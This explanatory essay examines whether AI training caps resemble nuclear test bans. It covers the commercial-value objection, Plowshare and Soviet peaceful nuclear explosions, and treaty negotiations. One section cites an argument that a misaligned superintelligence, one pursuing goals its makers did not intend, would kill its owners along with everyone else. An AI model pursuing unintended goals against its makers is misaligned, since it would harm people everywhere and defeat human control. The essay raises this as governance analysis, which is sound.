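# Commercial value of AI training and the comparison with nuclear test bans

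## What is the argument that commercial value sets AI training apart from nuclear tests?

Some proposals for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) would ban the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Supporters often cite the treaties that limited nuclear tests as evidence that rival powers can agree to such limits. A common objection is that nuclear tests had almost no commercial value, whereas a large training run produces a product that firms sell, so giving up training runs costs more.

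### Nuclear tests and the test bans

A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a state sets off to develop or check a weapon. Designers learn whether a new warhead works and how powerful its explosion is, and military planners learn how far they can rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' online summary, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, links the explosive power of reliable, tested warheads to first-strike capability, the ability to destroy an enemy's forces before the enemy can launch them.

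The 1963 treaty signed by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the Arms Control Association lists as in force since December 1990, bars the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

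### Training runs and who limits them now

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. It produces a new model or substantially improves an old one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute cap is a rule that forbids runs above a stated number of FLOP. People worry about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that counts the 1963 test ban among its precedents, treats limits based on the resulting model's abilities as preferable but uses compute because it is the available proxy.

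According to the same draft, sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. Training frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, takes vastly more. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that comes to roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, over a hundred thousand times what the sixteen chips perform in a week.

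Post-training is further training of an existing model to make it more useful or more capable. Inference is running a trained model to serve users or do work, such as generating a chatbot's answers. Firms spend money on training before they earn revenue from inference. A compute cap therefore restricts the step that creates the product, which comes before the sales.

In one respect, limits on AI training are more like a nuclear test ban than the objection suggests. After a test ban, a state can go on building warheads of a proven design, much as a firm under a compute cap can go on running the models it already has. But a ban on training restricts new products more than a test ban does. A state can build a new warhead without testing it, though it will trust it less. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima, for example, was an untested design. A firm can't sell a new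 model without training it.

As of early December 2026 no treaty in force caps AI training. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes of a treaty with China as something Washington may or may not ever want to pursue. What limits exist are the companies' own. On 30 November the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

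### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. States accept a limit more readily when they give up little by accepting it.
2. The test bans cost states military knowledge but almost no civilian income.
3. Large training runs yield models that customers pay to use.
4. So a limit on training costs more than a test ban did, and the test bans are weak evidence that states would accept one.

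The opening premise looks right, and the history of arms control gives it some support. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The test bans fit that pattern fairly well. In 1963 the signatories gave up explosions in the open air and kept the underground kind, and both superpowers went on to carry out many tests above 150 kilotons in that decade. In 1974 they gave up the biggest underground tests and kept the rest. The 1996 treaty leaves no explosion of any size to fall back on, and thirty years later it has not entered into force. (States may still behave better than they are willing to promise: Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes all the signatories as complying with it.)

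That history also weakens the argument. States balked at the 1996 test ban treaty even though almost no civilian income was at stake, so the military sacrifice alone was enough to deter them. The argument's conclusion therefore follows only if the military stakes of a training run are at least comparable to those of a nuclear test, so that the commercial loss is an additional sacrifice. If a warhead test mattered far more to a government than the next AI model does, giving up nuclear tests could be the greater sacrifice overall.

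The argument also leaves out what a state gains from restraint. Governments agree to give up something valuable when they fear the alternative more, so the high commercial value of AI training means only that they must see a correspondingly large danger before they agree to limit it.

### Three values inside one word

"Commercial value" combines three things that go to different parties: a firm's profit, the benefit to customers and the wider economy, and a state's advantage over its rivals. The second includes everything users gain beyond the price they pay. If a clinic pays for an hour's worth of software and saves ten hours of paperwork, most of the gain never appears in the seller's accounts. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the state's advantage. They think AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and that this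 is why the United States, China and others keep putting more money into it.

Nuclear tests were of great value to rival states but of very little value to customers or shareholders. The commercial objection, taken strictly, is therefore about profit and public benefit. State advantage was also at stake in 1963, and governments still accepted a partial limit on testing.

A single limit can reduce one of these values without affecting another. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a stop of perhaps ten years on training new frontier models. Factories would switch to chips that run existing models well but are of no practical use for training. If the United States and China both stopped, a company that uses a model to answer its customers' letters would keep that model. The public would lose ten years of better models,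 and the AI firms would lose whatever those models would have earned. The gap between the two countries would stay roughly the same, because neither could widen it by training. If only the United States stopped, American customers would be no worse off on the first day than under the joint stop, but the American lead would shrink with every training run in China. The technical rule is the same in both cases, but whether the state loses its advantage depends on who else obeys the rule.

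### Who makes the argument, and one reply

The clearest statement of this argument comes from Aaron Scher, who helped draft a treaty to halt AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher (2025) presented the treaty, written with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI. He listed precedents, including the American-Soviet agreements that stopped certain kinds of nuclear testing, and explained how AI differs from them. He said that private companies build AI while governments own nuclear weapons, that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and that the market for AI is much bigger.

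For that last point, Scher compared AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out, rather than with nuclear tests. He put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of that agreement and compared it with the $4 trillion stock-market value of the chip designer Nvidia. These figures measure different things, since the size of a market normally means a year's sales, while a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect for decades to come. The raw ratio is 400 to one, but Scher put the difference at roughly one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirty to one, and stressed how uncertain it was. Even thirty to one is a large gap, and AI surely has the greater commercial value, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to rely on.

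He answered with a second mismatch, one that favours restraint. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over opponents, so a state gains by testing warheads while its rival abstains. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner along with everyone else. If he is right, a state that trains one while its rival abstains destroys both states, and no amount of revenue makes up for that.

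This applies only to the training run that actually crosses the line. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where nobody knows which run will be the fatal one. Every run before it still earns money and gives its owner a lead. A government therefore has to weigh the income from the next run against its own estimate of the chance that the run will be fatal, and a government that puts that chance near zero will consider only the income. Scher granted in the same talk that AI is not yet universally regarded as dangerous in the way that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are. Since then, the American public, at least, has come to want caution. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, but he also says the American president opposes any binding regulation.

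Scher also claimed less for his precedents than people who raise the objection tend to assume. He offered them to show that dangerous technology has been controlled before, and said outright that this did not make a treaty easy. A difference in commercial value barely weakens that claim, though it substantially weakens the stronger claim that states would accept a compute cap because they accepted test bans.

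Other writers reject nuclear comparisons for AI more broadly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses are likely to be commercial or at least non-military, and that it has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few states could withhold. Companies also have reason to spread their models widely, because they make money that way. This adds to the argument from cost, since commercial value then makes a limit harder to enforce as well as giving firms a motive to resist it. The commentary's remaining point is harder to reconcile with the objection. It argues that owning even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. If so, a country that stops slightly short of the frontier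 loses only slightly, which ought to make a cap easier to accept, though the commentary allows that superintelligence might change this. Its main target is the system that keeps nuclear materials away from states without weapons. A test ban instead stops states that already have the technology from developing it further, and a compute cap looks more like a test ban.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stress that AI is built mainly by firms. By their count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Nuclear test bans required governments to restrict their own laboratories, whereas a compute cap would require them to restrict private companies, which answer to shareholders and have the means to lobby.

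The strength of the commercial objection depends on which part of nuclear history AI training is compared with. Klyman and Piliero's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training to uranium enrichment, because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. Enrichment also has commercial value, since it fuels power stations that sell electricity, so the objection is much weaker here. But states could control enrichment without shutting the power stations, because a reactor can run on fuel far below bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero see no similar dividing line in AI, where the system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

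The weight of the objection therefore depends on three questions. The first is how large the value is to firms, the public and states, and whether it was really so small for nuclear explosions. The second is whether the value would be lost if all the leading firms or states held back together, or whether the loss comes mostly from falling behind. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI complained of the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause and asked for common standards so that cautious developers would not lose ground. That disadvantage comes from one firm stopping while its rivals carry on, and much of it would disappear if they stopped as well. The third is whether a limit can preserve the value by forbidding the next frontier run while customers go on using existing models.

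## Did nuclear explosions ever have a paying civilian use?

The second step of the commercial objection holds that states gave up almost no civilian income when they limited nuclear tests. For about three decades, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to make peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) pay. PNEs are explosions set off for a civilian purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas. The American programme, Project Plowshare, fired 27 shots between December 1961 and May 1973 and led to no commercial operation. The Soviet programme fired more than four times as many between 1965 and 1988, and some of those were useful.

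### What the planners hoped for

The hydrogen bomb made civilian nuclear explosions look affordable. Fission bombs use expensive uranium or plutonium and leave a lot of long-lived radioactive debris. A thermonuclear explosive still needs a small fission trigger, but the rest of its fuel is fairly cheap deuterium and lithium. According to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998), the main technical history of the subject, bomb designers saw a chance to cut both the price and the radioactivity of a given blast by about a factor of ten. Milo Nordyke was something of an insider, having headed a research centre at Livermore, the Californian weapons laboratory that led Plowshare.

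The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons programme and promoted civilian nuclear power, set up Plowshare in 1957. By the end of 1958 Livermore's director, the physicist Edward Teller, had a list of projects that included two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula and extracting oil from tar sands. The most ambitious serious plan was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. Congress authorised $17.5 million in 1964 to study it (Pell, 2023, *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?*).

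Soviet planners also considered a canal to carry water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Volga basin and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear explosives would have dug the central 65 kilometres, and preliminary estimates put the cost of the canal at between a third and a half of the cost with ordinary digging. *Review of the Soviet program on nuclear explosives for the national economy*, an American conference paper from 1970, counted eight proposed Soviet projects and seven completed ones, and noted that the Soviet descriptions generally ended with a statement of the project's economic value.

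### Digging with nuclear explosives

To dig a crater, engineers have to bury the explosive shallow enough for the blast to throw the earth out, but deep enough for the ground to hold back most of the radioactivity. In July 1962 the AEC fired a 104-kiloton explosive called Sedan 194 metres under the Nevada desert. The ground rose in a dome 90 metres high, then burst and threw out more than 10 million tonnes of earth, according to *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a summary by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. The crater was 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide.

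Sedan succeeded at moving earth, but it produced more fallout than any other Plowshare shot. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) describes detectable fallout as far away as South Dakota and Illinois, and milk in Utah containing radioactive iodine, which collects in children's thyroid glands. State officials vowed to pull contaminated food from the market and bill the AEC.

Between 1963 and 1970 the engineers used nine shots to develop cleaner explosives. By Nordyke's account, a crater dug with the final design would have released less fission debris than a 20-ton (not kiloton) fission explosion. But a canal needs long rows of craters, and planners still thought that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes along the Central American routes. Forecasts were not very reliable either. A 1965 shot called Palanquin released more radiation than predicted, and its debris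 nearly drifted into Canada. In 1970 the canal commission advised Washington not to base any decision about a canal on nuclear excavation becoming available. The AEC phased out its excavation work soon afterwards.

Some of the projects would have been poor investments even if the explosives had left no radioactive contamination. The harbour planned for Cape Thompson in Alaska would have been frozen for nine months of the year, and the coal meant to justify it was far away and reachable only by dog team. The Inupiat living nearby organised against the plan, and biologists showed that fallout from earlier weapons tests was already passing from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. By 1962 the AEC had put the harbour on indefinite hold.

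The Soviet canal failed for a different reason. In February 1971 engineers fired three 15-kiloton explosives in a row at the southern end of the route. The blasts dug a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but the waterlogged ground slumped back in and left it only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested. The canal stayed in Soviet plans until the mid-1980s, when worries about diverting Arctic rivers ended it. The best result of Soviet excavation was the reservoir at Chagan in Kazakhstan, which still provided water for cattle in the 1990s.

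### The gas wells as an investment

Gas stimulation largely avoided the fallout problem, because the explosions took place a kilometre or more underground. Some rock holds plenty of gas but releases it too slowly to repay the cost of a well. A nuclear explosion cracks such rock and opens a cavity, and the cavity's roof then collapses, leaving a column of rubble called a chimney. Gas drains into the chimney, and a well brings it to the surface. According to Pell, a 1967 report suggested that this method could add at least 18 years to the national gas supply at a fraction of the usual cost.

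The AEC and its industrial partners tried it three times:

- **Gasbuggy**, New Mexico, December 1967. A 29-kiloton explosive made a chimney about 100 metres high. Planners had expected to recover 67% of the gas in the rock, seven times what conventional stimulation would yield. The El Paso Natural Gas Company never managed to sell any of it.
- **Rulison**, Colorado, September 1969. After a 40-kiloton explosion the well produced nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month, as much as the region normally produced in six years. The Austral Oil Company spent nearly double the original estimate and got nothing back.
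- **Rio Blanco**, Colorado, May 1973. Three 33-kiloton explosives, stacked in one hole, should have opened a single tall chimney. They left separate cavities, and the top one held no gas. The project cost $8.9 million, 85% of it private money.

The standard figures for the whole nuclear gas stimulation effort come from a 2022 government fact sheet on Plowshare, published by the Nevada National Security Site (formerly the Nevada Test Site). By 1974, about $82 million had been invested. Producing all the recoverable gas would have taken 25 years and returned 15 to 40% of that, or roughly $12 million to $33 million. Even in the best case, the investors would have lost about $49 million.

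The return is even lower after accounting for the delay in income. Each dollar spent would have brought back between 8 and 23 cents in present value if the income had arrived evenly over the 25 years and the investors could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. Gas wells tend to produce most in their early years, so the true figure might be a little higher. The fact sheet doesn't cite the study behind its 15 to 40%, so the range is best treated as an official estimate of unknown quality.

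Rulison looks no better when judged on its own cost, which may be fairer than charging three experimental wells with the cost of a whole research programme. Distillations cites a National Science Foundation study that put Rulison's cost at nearly $11 million and the value of its gas at no more than $1.5 million, or about 14 cents on the dollar. Later wells would surely have been cheaper, but Nordyke writes that the method needed hundreds of wells over several decades to be viable, and that this prospect daunted potential sponsors.

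The World Nuclear Association disagrees, saying that the wells produced less gas than expected but enough to be commercially viable if the gas had not been too contaminated to sell. It gives no figures. The 15 to 40% estimate is already based on the assumption that someone buys the gas, and in 1976 a representative of the federal energy research agency told a conference that nuclear fracturing was "not commercially attractive" at that stage. On this evidence, the wells would have lost money even if the gas had found buyers.

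They had no willing customers, of course. The explosions put tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the gas, and the producers had no way to filter it out. The expected dose was small: the designers developed a special low-tritium explosive, and projections for commercial use put public exposure below 1% of natural background radiation. Accounts differ on who then refused the gas. Pell writes that the AEC would not let Austral sell Rulison's, while Distillations writes that officials declared it safe and the public wouldn't have it. At Rio Blanco the regulator refused permission after strontium-90 turned up. (The Nevada fact sheet's claim that the early gas shots caused no radioactive releases is true of the explosions themselves, but the operators later burned off gas at the wellhead, and public health monitoring at Gasbuggy found tritium in the surroundings when they did.)

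Nuclear explosives also faced strong competition from conventional methods. Drillers could already open up rock with acid or ordinary explosives, and cheaper non-nuclear fracturing later proved suitable for most American gas fields. Companies considered the gas around Rulison worth pursuing, but they did so without nuclear explosives. By August 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association, the authorities had issued 84 drilling permits within five kilometres of the site of the nuclear explosion.

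Public opposition grew with each explosion. Conservation groups went to court over Rulison, and by the time of Rio Blanco a federal law required the AEC to publish an environmental impact statement and invite comment. In its final report on Plowshare, the AEC conceded that "the whole concept tends to appall people." Livermore's *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes* (1986) attributes the programme's end in 1977 to public concern about the environment and waning industrial interest. Distillations puts Plowshare's total cost at $700 million.

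### What the Soviet programme achieved

The Soviet Union carried out about 124 peaceful nuclear explosions. Nordyke lists 122 by date and purpose. The World Nuclear Association gives 124, or about 156 with the shots that developed special explosives, and warns that secrecy and simultaneous firings make every such count approximate. One uncertain case, mentioned by Nordyke, is a 1982 tremor that Russian geoscientists attribute to the programme but that the Russian atomic ministry's publications omit. The breakdown below uses Nordyke's list.

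The largest group, 39 explosions, produced sound waves for mapping the Earth's interior. Geologists laid out lines of seismometers between 1,500 and 4,000 kilometres long and set off three or four explosions along each. The echoes revealed structure down to 200 or 300 kilometres, whereas chemical explosives had reached 30 to 40. The ministry claims that the data helped confirm about twenty gas deposits in Siberia. Nordyke is more cautious and expects the data to be useful mainly for the science of the deep crust.

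Another 25 explosions made storage cavities in salt for gas condensate, a valuable liquid that comes up with natural gas. In some Soviet fields the condensate contained so much hydrogen sulphide that storing it above ground would have required expensive corrosion-resistant pressure tanks. One 15-kiloton explosion near Orenburg made a cavity of 50,000 cubic metres, which the industry put into service. At Astrakhan the cavities reportedly allowed gas processing to start well before conventional storage would have been ready.

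The most dramatic use was sealing wells that had blown out of control. In December 1963 drillers at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan lost control of a well that then burned more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, about twice what Rulison produced in its best month. Attempts to cap it failed for almost three years, during which it must have consumed some 12 billion cubic metres. Engineers then drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, deep in a layer of clay, and in September 1966 they fired a 30-kiloton explosive there. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. They repeated the method four times, and it worked in four of the five cases. (Nordyke records a failure in northern Russia in 1981. The World Nuclear Association places the failure in Ukraine in 1972, at a well that Nordyke counts as sealed.)

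Two explosions near the city of Sterlitamak created deep underground dumps for industrial waste that would have clogged an ordinary disposal well. One received more than 23 million cubic metres of waste from a soda factory between 1976 and 1993. Nordyke reports estimated savings of more than 70 million roubles at that site and 100 to 200 million at the other, in 1990 roubles. Gas stimulation also went much better than in America. At one Siberian field, output from a test hole rose from at most 5,000 cubic metres a day to over 100,000, and by Soviet calculations the whole project was worth 100 million roubles in 1980 prices.

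At best, these sums measure public benefit, not profit in the ordinary sense. The Soviet state supplied the explosives, ran the industries that used them and set the prices. The waste-disposal figures are savings "to the environment" that no customer paid for. Most of the sums come from the ministry that ran the programme.

A smaller technical success did not quickly bring income. Two experiments on the Kola peninsula broke up more than 1.5 million tonnes of phosphate ore, leaving miners needing only about a seventh of the usual chemical explosive to finish the job. In 1994, 22 years after the first experiment, the ore that miners had dug out still had not gone to the refinery because nobody had built a road there.

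### Did any use beat the conventional alternative?

A fair comparison has to include clean-up, which makes several of the Soviet successes look worse. Water leaked into six of the 23 storage cavities that Nordyke counts. Flooding ruins a cavity and dissolves the radioactive salt at the bottom, which can then contaminate anything that comes to the surface. At the first storage site, spills contaminated about 3,000 tonnes of soil. In the Osinskii oil field near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised output by more than half, but radioactive caesium and strontium began to appear in nearby holes by 1978. Ten years later they had reached some 65 production wells, and the region's refineries now refuse the oil.

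Even the seismic surveys, which used fairly small and deep explosions, had a serious accident. In 1978 the heat of drilling or sealing a hole in Siberia melted the permafrost around it, and the explosion blew radioactive gas and steam out through the gap this left. The plume travelled 150 kilometres over empty forest, and the authorities still keep people out of a two-kilometre zone.

Nordyke counts more than 100 sites in Russia with buried high-level radioactivity, where the authorities must restrict and monitor activity forever. His closing assessment does not estimate what that will cost, but he still judges that seismic surveying and oil stimulation appear to have had a net benefit at minimal public risk. That seems right for the surveys, which did something chemical explosives had not managed. It is harder to accept for oil stimulation, given what happened at Perm. The Soviet oil industry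 also never adopted the method on an industrial scale, even though it had no shareholders and little organised public opposition to worry about.

Putting out burning wells is the strongest example of a civilian use that paid. At Urtabulak, every other method Soviet engineers tried had failed. The explosion stopped an enormous daily loss, and the ministry found no radiation above background at the surface afterwards. Nordyke adds that American techniques of the time might possibly have closed the wells without a nuclear explosive, so the method was better only than the alternatives available in the Soviet Union. The programme also needed it only five times. The two waste dumps may have been worth their cost as well, though Nordyke finds it curious that nobody built a third.

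Rare uses like these could not support an industry. James Schlesinger identified the problem with more common uses soon after he joined the AEC in 1971. Peaceful explosions would matter economically only if a country set off a great many of them at many sites, and each could release radioactivity near people's homes. The method could therefore have no future even if a few shots succeeded technically.

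### Payoff achieved and payoff expected

"Almost no civilian payoff" is therefore accurate for the United States, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars and earned nothing. It is too strong for the Soviet Union, which gained a few real benefits, though they were small relative to the national economy and smaller still after clean-up.

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty has to judge by what it expects to lose, and expectations for civilian nuclear explosions were much higher than the results. In 1963 the Sedan test was a year old and the gas experiments had not begun. In 1969 the Soviet state planning agency approved the Pechora canal, and an American oil company was about to explode a nuclear device under Colorado, largely at private expense. A few years later, Livermore's *Review of Soviet data on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* judged that the Soviet programme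 must be approaching routine industrial technology in some areas. American optimism had faded by 1976, when *Peaceful nuclear explosions*, a Cornell review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that twenty years of American work had still not shown that such explosions were useful. Soviet negotiators continued to defend peaceful explosions into 1977.

The early test bans therefore put some hoped-for civilian value at risk, so the objection is too strong if it assumes that this value was zero from the start. But the people who hoped for it were mainly in weapons laboratories, a few ministries and a few gas companies. No firm depended on income from peaceful explosions, and customers would not have noticed if the explosions had stopped.

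## How did the test ban treaties deal with peaceful explosions?

The civilian case for peaceful explosions was weak, but the negotiators of every major test ban treaty still had to decide what to do about them. These explosions were a problem because a peaceful nuclear explosive is the same kind of device as a warhead. A government that fires one to dig a canal learns whether the design works and how much energy it releases, just as it would from a weapon test. Foreign seismometers can estimate the size of the explosion, but not what the government wanted to learn from it.

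The same people also built both the peaceful explosives and the weapons. By Nordyke's account, a chief weapons designer ran the Soviet programme at the start, and Plowshare paid for 16 tests to develop new devices. One new design was less than 200 millimetres across, about the width of a heavy artillery shell, so that it would fit down a gas well. In 1958, before the Soviet Union had its own programme, its chief delegate to a Geneva conference dismissed the American programme as a "cover" for continuing to test bombs.

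### The exemption that Washington traded away

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to write the treaty that left only underground explosions legal. The Western draft would also have allowed peaceful explosions in the air, in space and under water if all three governments agreed. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, reported the resulting argument in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*.

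The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said the treaty already had one large gap, because it didn't cover underground explosions, and that a second gap for peaceful explosions would make it look weaker to the public. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, pointed out that the Soviet Union could veto any peaceful explosion it disliked. Gromyko answered that he wasn't worried about who approved the explosions, and that each country could in any case decide for itself about peaceful explosions underground. Hailsham replied that this didn't solve the problem, because large engineering projects would vent radioactive material into the air. He had also noticed that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests, so read literally, it allowed peaceful explosions anywhere.

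Harriman told Gromyko that Americans had high hopes for peaceful explosions and that the treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Washington also wanted a clause that would let a country withdraw, mainly in case China began testing, but Gromyko opposed that too. The next day Harriman said the withdrawal clause was "absolutely essential" and more important than peaceful uses, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*.

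An editor's footnote to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* shows that by 16 July, the day of the first argument, Washington had already approved Harriman's plan to trade the exemption for a right to withdraw. Washington then suggested keeping the part of the exemption that required unanimous consent, to win support in Congress, but Harriman had already tried this and failed. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that he told Gromyko that day that the United States would drop the exemption, "though with reluctance", if the Soviets accepted the American wording on withdrawal. Three days later the two sides settled the wording by changing the English translation and leaving the Russian text unchanged.

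The treaty therefore bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department history, quotes the official explanation that George Ball, the acting secretary of state, gave President Kennedy. Ball wrote that the treaty covered peaceful explosions because of the "difficulty of differentiating" them from weapon tests "without additional controls". This was a good reason, but it can't have been the only one, because the American government had offered to permit peaceful explosions, subject to a veto, until it found something it wanted more.

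Both sides left open the possibility of allowing peaceful explosions later. At the meeting on 22 July, Harriman mentioned a new canal across Panama and recalled that Khrushchev had spoken to him about Soviet canals and reversing a river. He wanted it on record that any party could later ask for an amendment to allow such work. Gromyko agreed that the Soviet position did not prejudge the future, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The parties never adopted such an amendment, and when they held an amendment conference in 1991, they considered extending the ban to underground explosions.

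### Chagan and the debris rule

The 1963 treaty also bans underground explosions that cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. A deep explosion in a gas field could usually satisfy this rule, but an explosion that digs a crater has to break the surface, and the American canal would have crossed a narrow strip of land between other countries.

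The treaty sets no threshold for how much debris counts as a violation, but Pell explains that the AEC thought only radioactivity above internationally accepted standards would break the rule. The AEC was confident of staying below those standards, so its reading would have made a canal possible.

The Soviet Union posed the first serious test of the rule on 15 January 1965, when it fired a 140-kiloton explosive at Chagan, on the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, to make a reservoir. It was the most powerful explosion of the Soviet civilian programme. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* lists it among seven Soviet engineering explosions at the site. The blast left a crater about 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep and released roughly a fifth of its radioactive fission products into the air.

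American aircraft and ground stations were watching for this kind of evidence, and the U.S. Air Force collected the explosion's debris in the Far East. On 19 January the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that the explosion had vented, though not enough to expose anyone measurably, and that the State Department had asked Moscow for an explanation. The same day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Rusk suggested that the Soviets might have misjudged the explosion's power or depth, but its designers had intended it to break the surface.

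Six days later Dobrynin essentially denied that any debris could have crossed the border. Rusk told him that it clearly had, and the State Department followed up with a written note. According to the National Security Archive (2013), which published the documents, the two governments had never discussed the meaning of "debris" before signing. Moscow thought the rule covered only radioactive particles, while Washington thought it also covered gases. Washington was holding the Soviets to a rather strict reading of the rule, while the AEC's canal plans relied on a lenient one.

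The treaty survived, and the Soviets kept digging with nuclear explosives, including three fired on the Pechora canal route in 1971. Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted to press the other very hard, because both countries' weapon tests leaked too. In December 1970 the American weapon test Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air and particles across the Canadian border. A year later an American official told a British diplomat that there had been six Soviet leaks in the past year, and that the "gentlemen's agreement" against publicising such incidents benefited both sides.

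The debris rule therefore constrained civilian excavation less than its wording suggests. It turned a crater near a border into a diplomatic incident, which was a problem for an American canal that needed other countries' consent. But the rule could not stop a government willing to deny the evidence.

### Article V and India's explosion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though not a test ban, also had to deal with peaceful explosions. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could join only by promising not to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". They gave up civilian nuclear explosives as well as bombs, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union were both saying that civilian explosives had a bright future.

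Article V compensated these countries by promising them the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", without discrimination and under international observation. The price of the explosives was to be "as low as possible" and exclude research and development costs. In effect, a nuclear power would bring and detonate the explosive, and the customer would keep the canal or the gas. The arrangement wasn't a loophole for countries that wanted a bomb, because it didn't give customers access to the technology.

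No country ever obtained a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret the article in light of the 1996 ban on all nuclear explosions, which left little of its promise to share the benefits of peaceful ones.

India refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had joined the 1963 treaty, but that treaty allowed underground explosions for any purpose if the radioactive debris stayed within the country's borders. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, and India maintained that it had done so.

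The peaceful label was more believable in 1974 than it is now. The United States had fired three nuclear explosives in a Colorado gas field only a year earlier, and the Soviet Union was setting off several peaceful explosions a year. But no civilian project followed in India, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb. The test had given India a working nuclear explosive while letting it claim a civilian purpose. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export controls.

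### Why a 150-kiloton limit needed two treaties

Less than seven weeks after India's explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited their underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Article III, as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, states that the limits "do not extend to" underground explosions for peaceful purposes and leaves those to a later agreement. On its own, this exemption would have let either government detonate a 500-kiloton warhead outside its test site and claim it was research for a canal.

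The White House wrote in 1976 that there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a peaceful explosive (Ford Library, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*). The two governments therefore negotiated a companion treaty, which they signed in May 1976, almost two years after the first.

The companion treaty distinguishes peaceful explosions from weapon tests mainly by place. Weapon tests happen at declared test sites, and peaceful explosions happen elsewhere. The limits, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), are as follows:

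- A single explosion may not exceed 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapon test.
- A group of explosions may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify each explosion and measure its yield.
- No group may exceed 1,500 kilotons in total.

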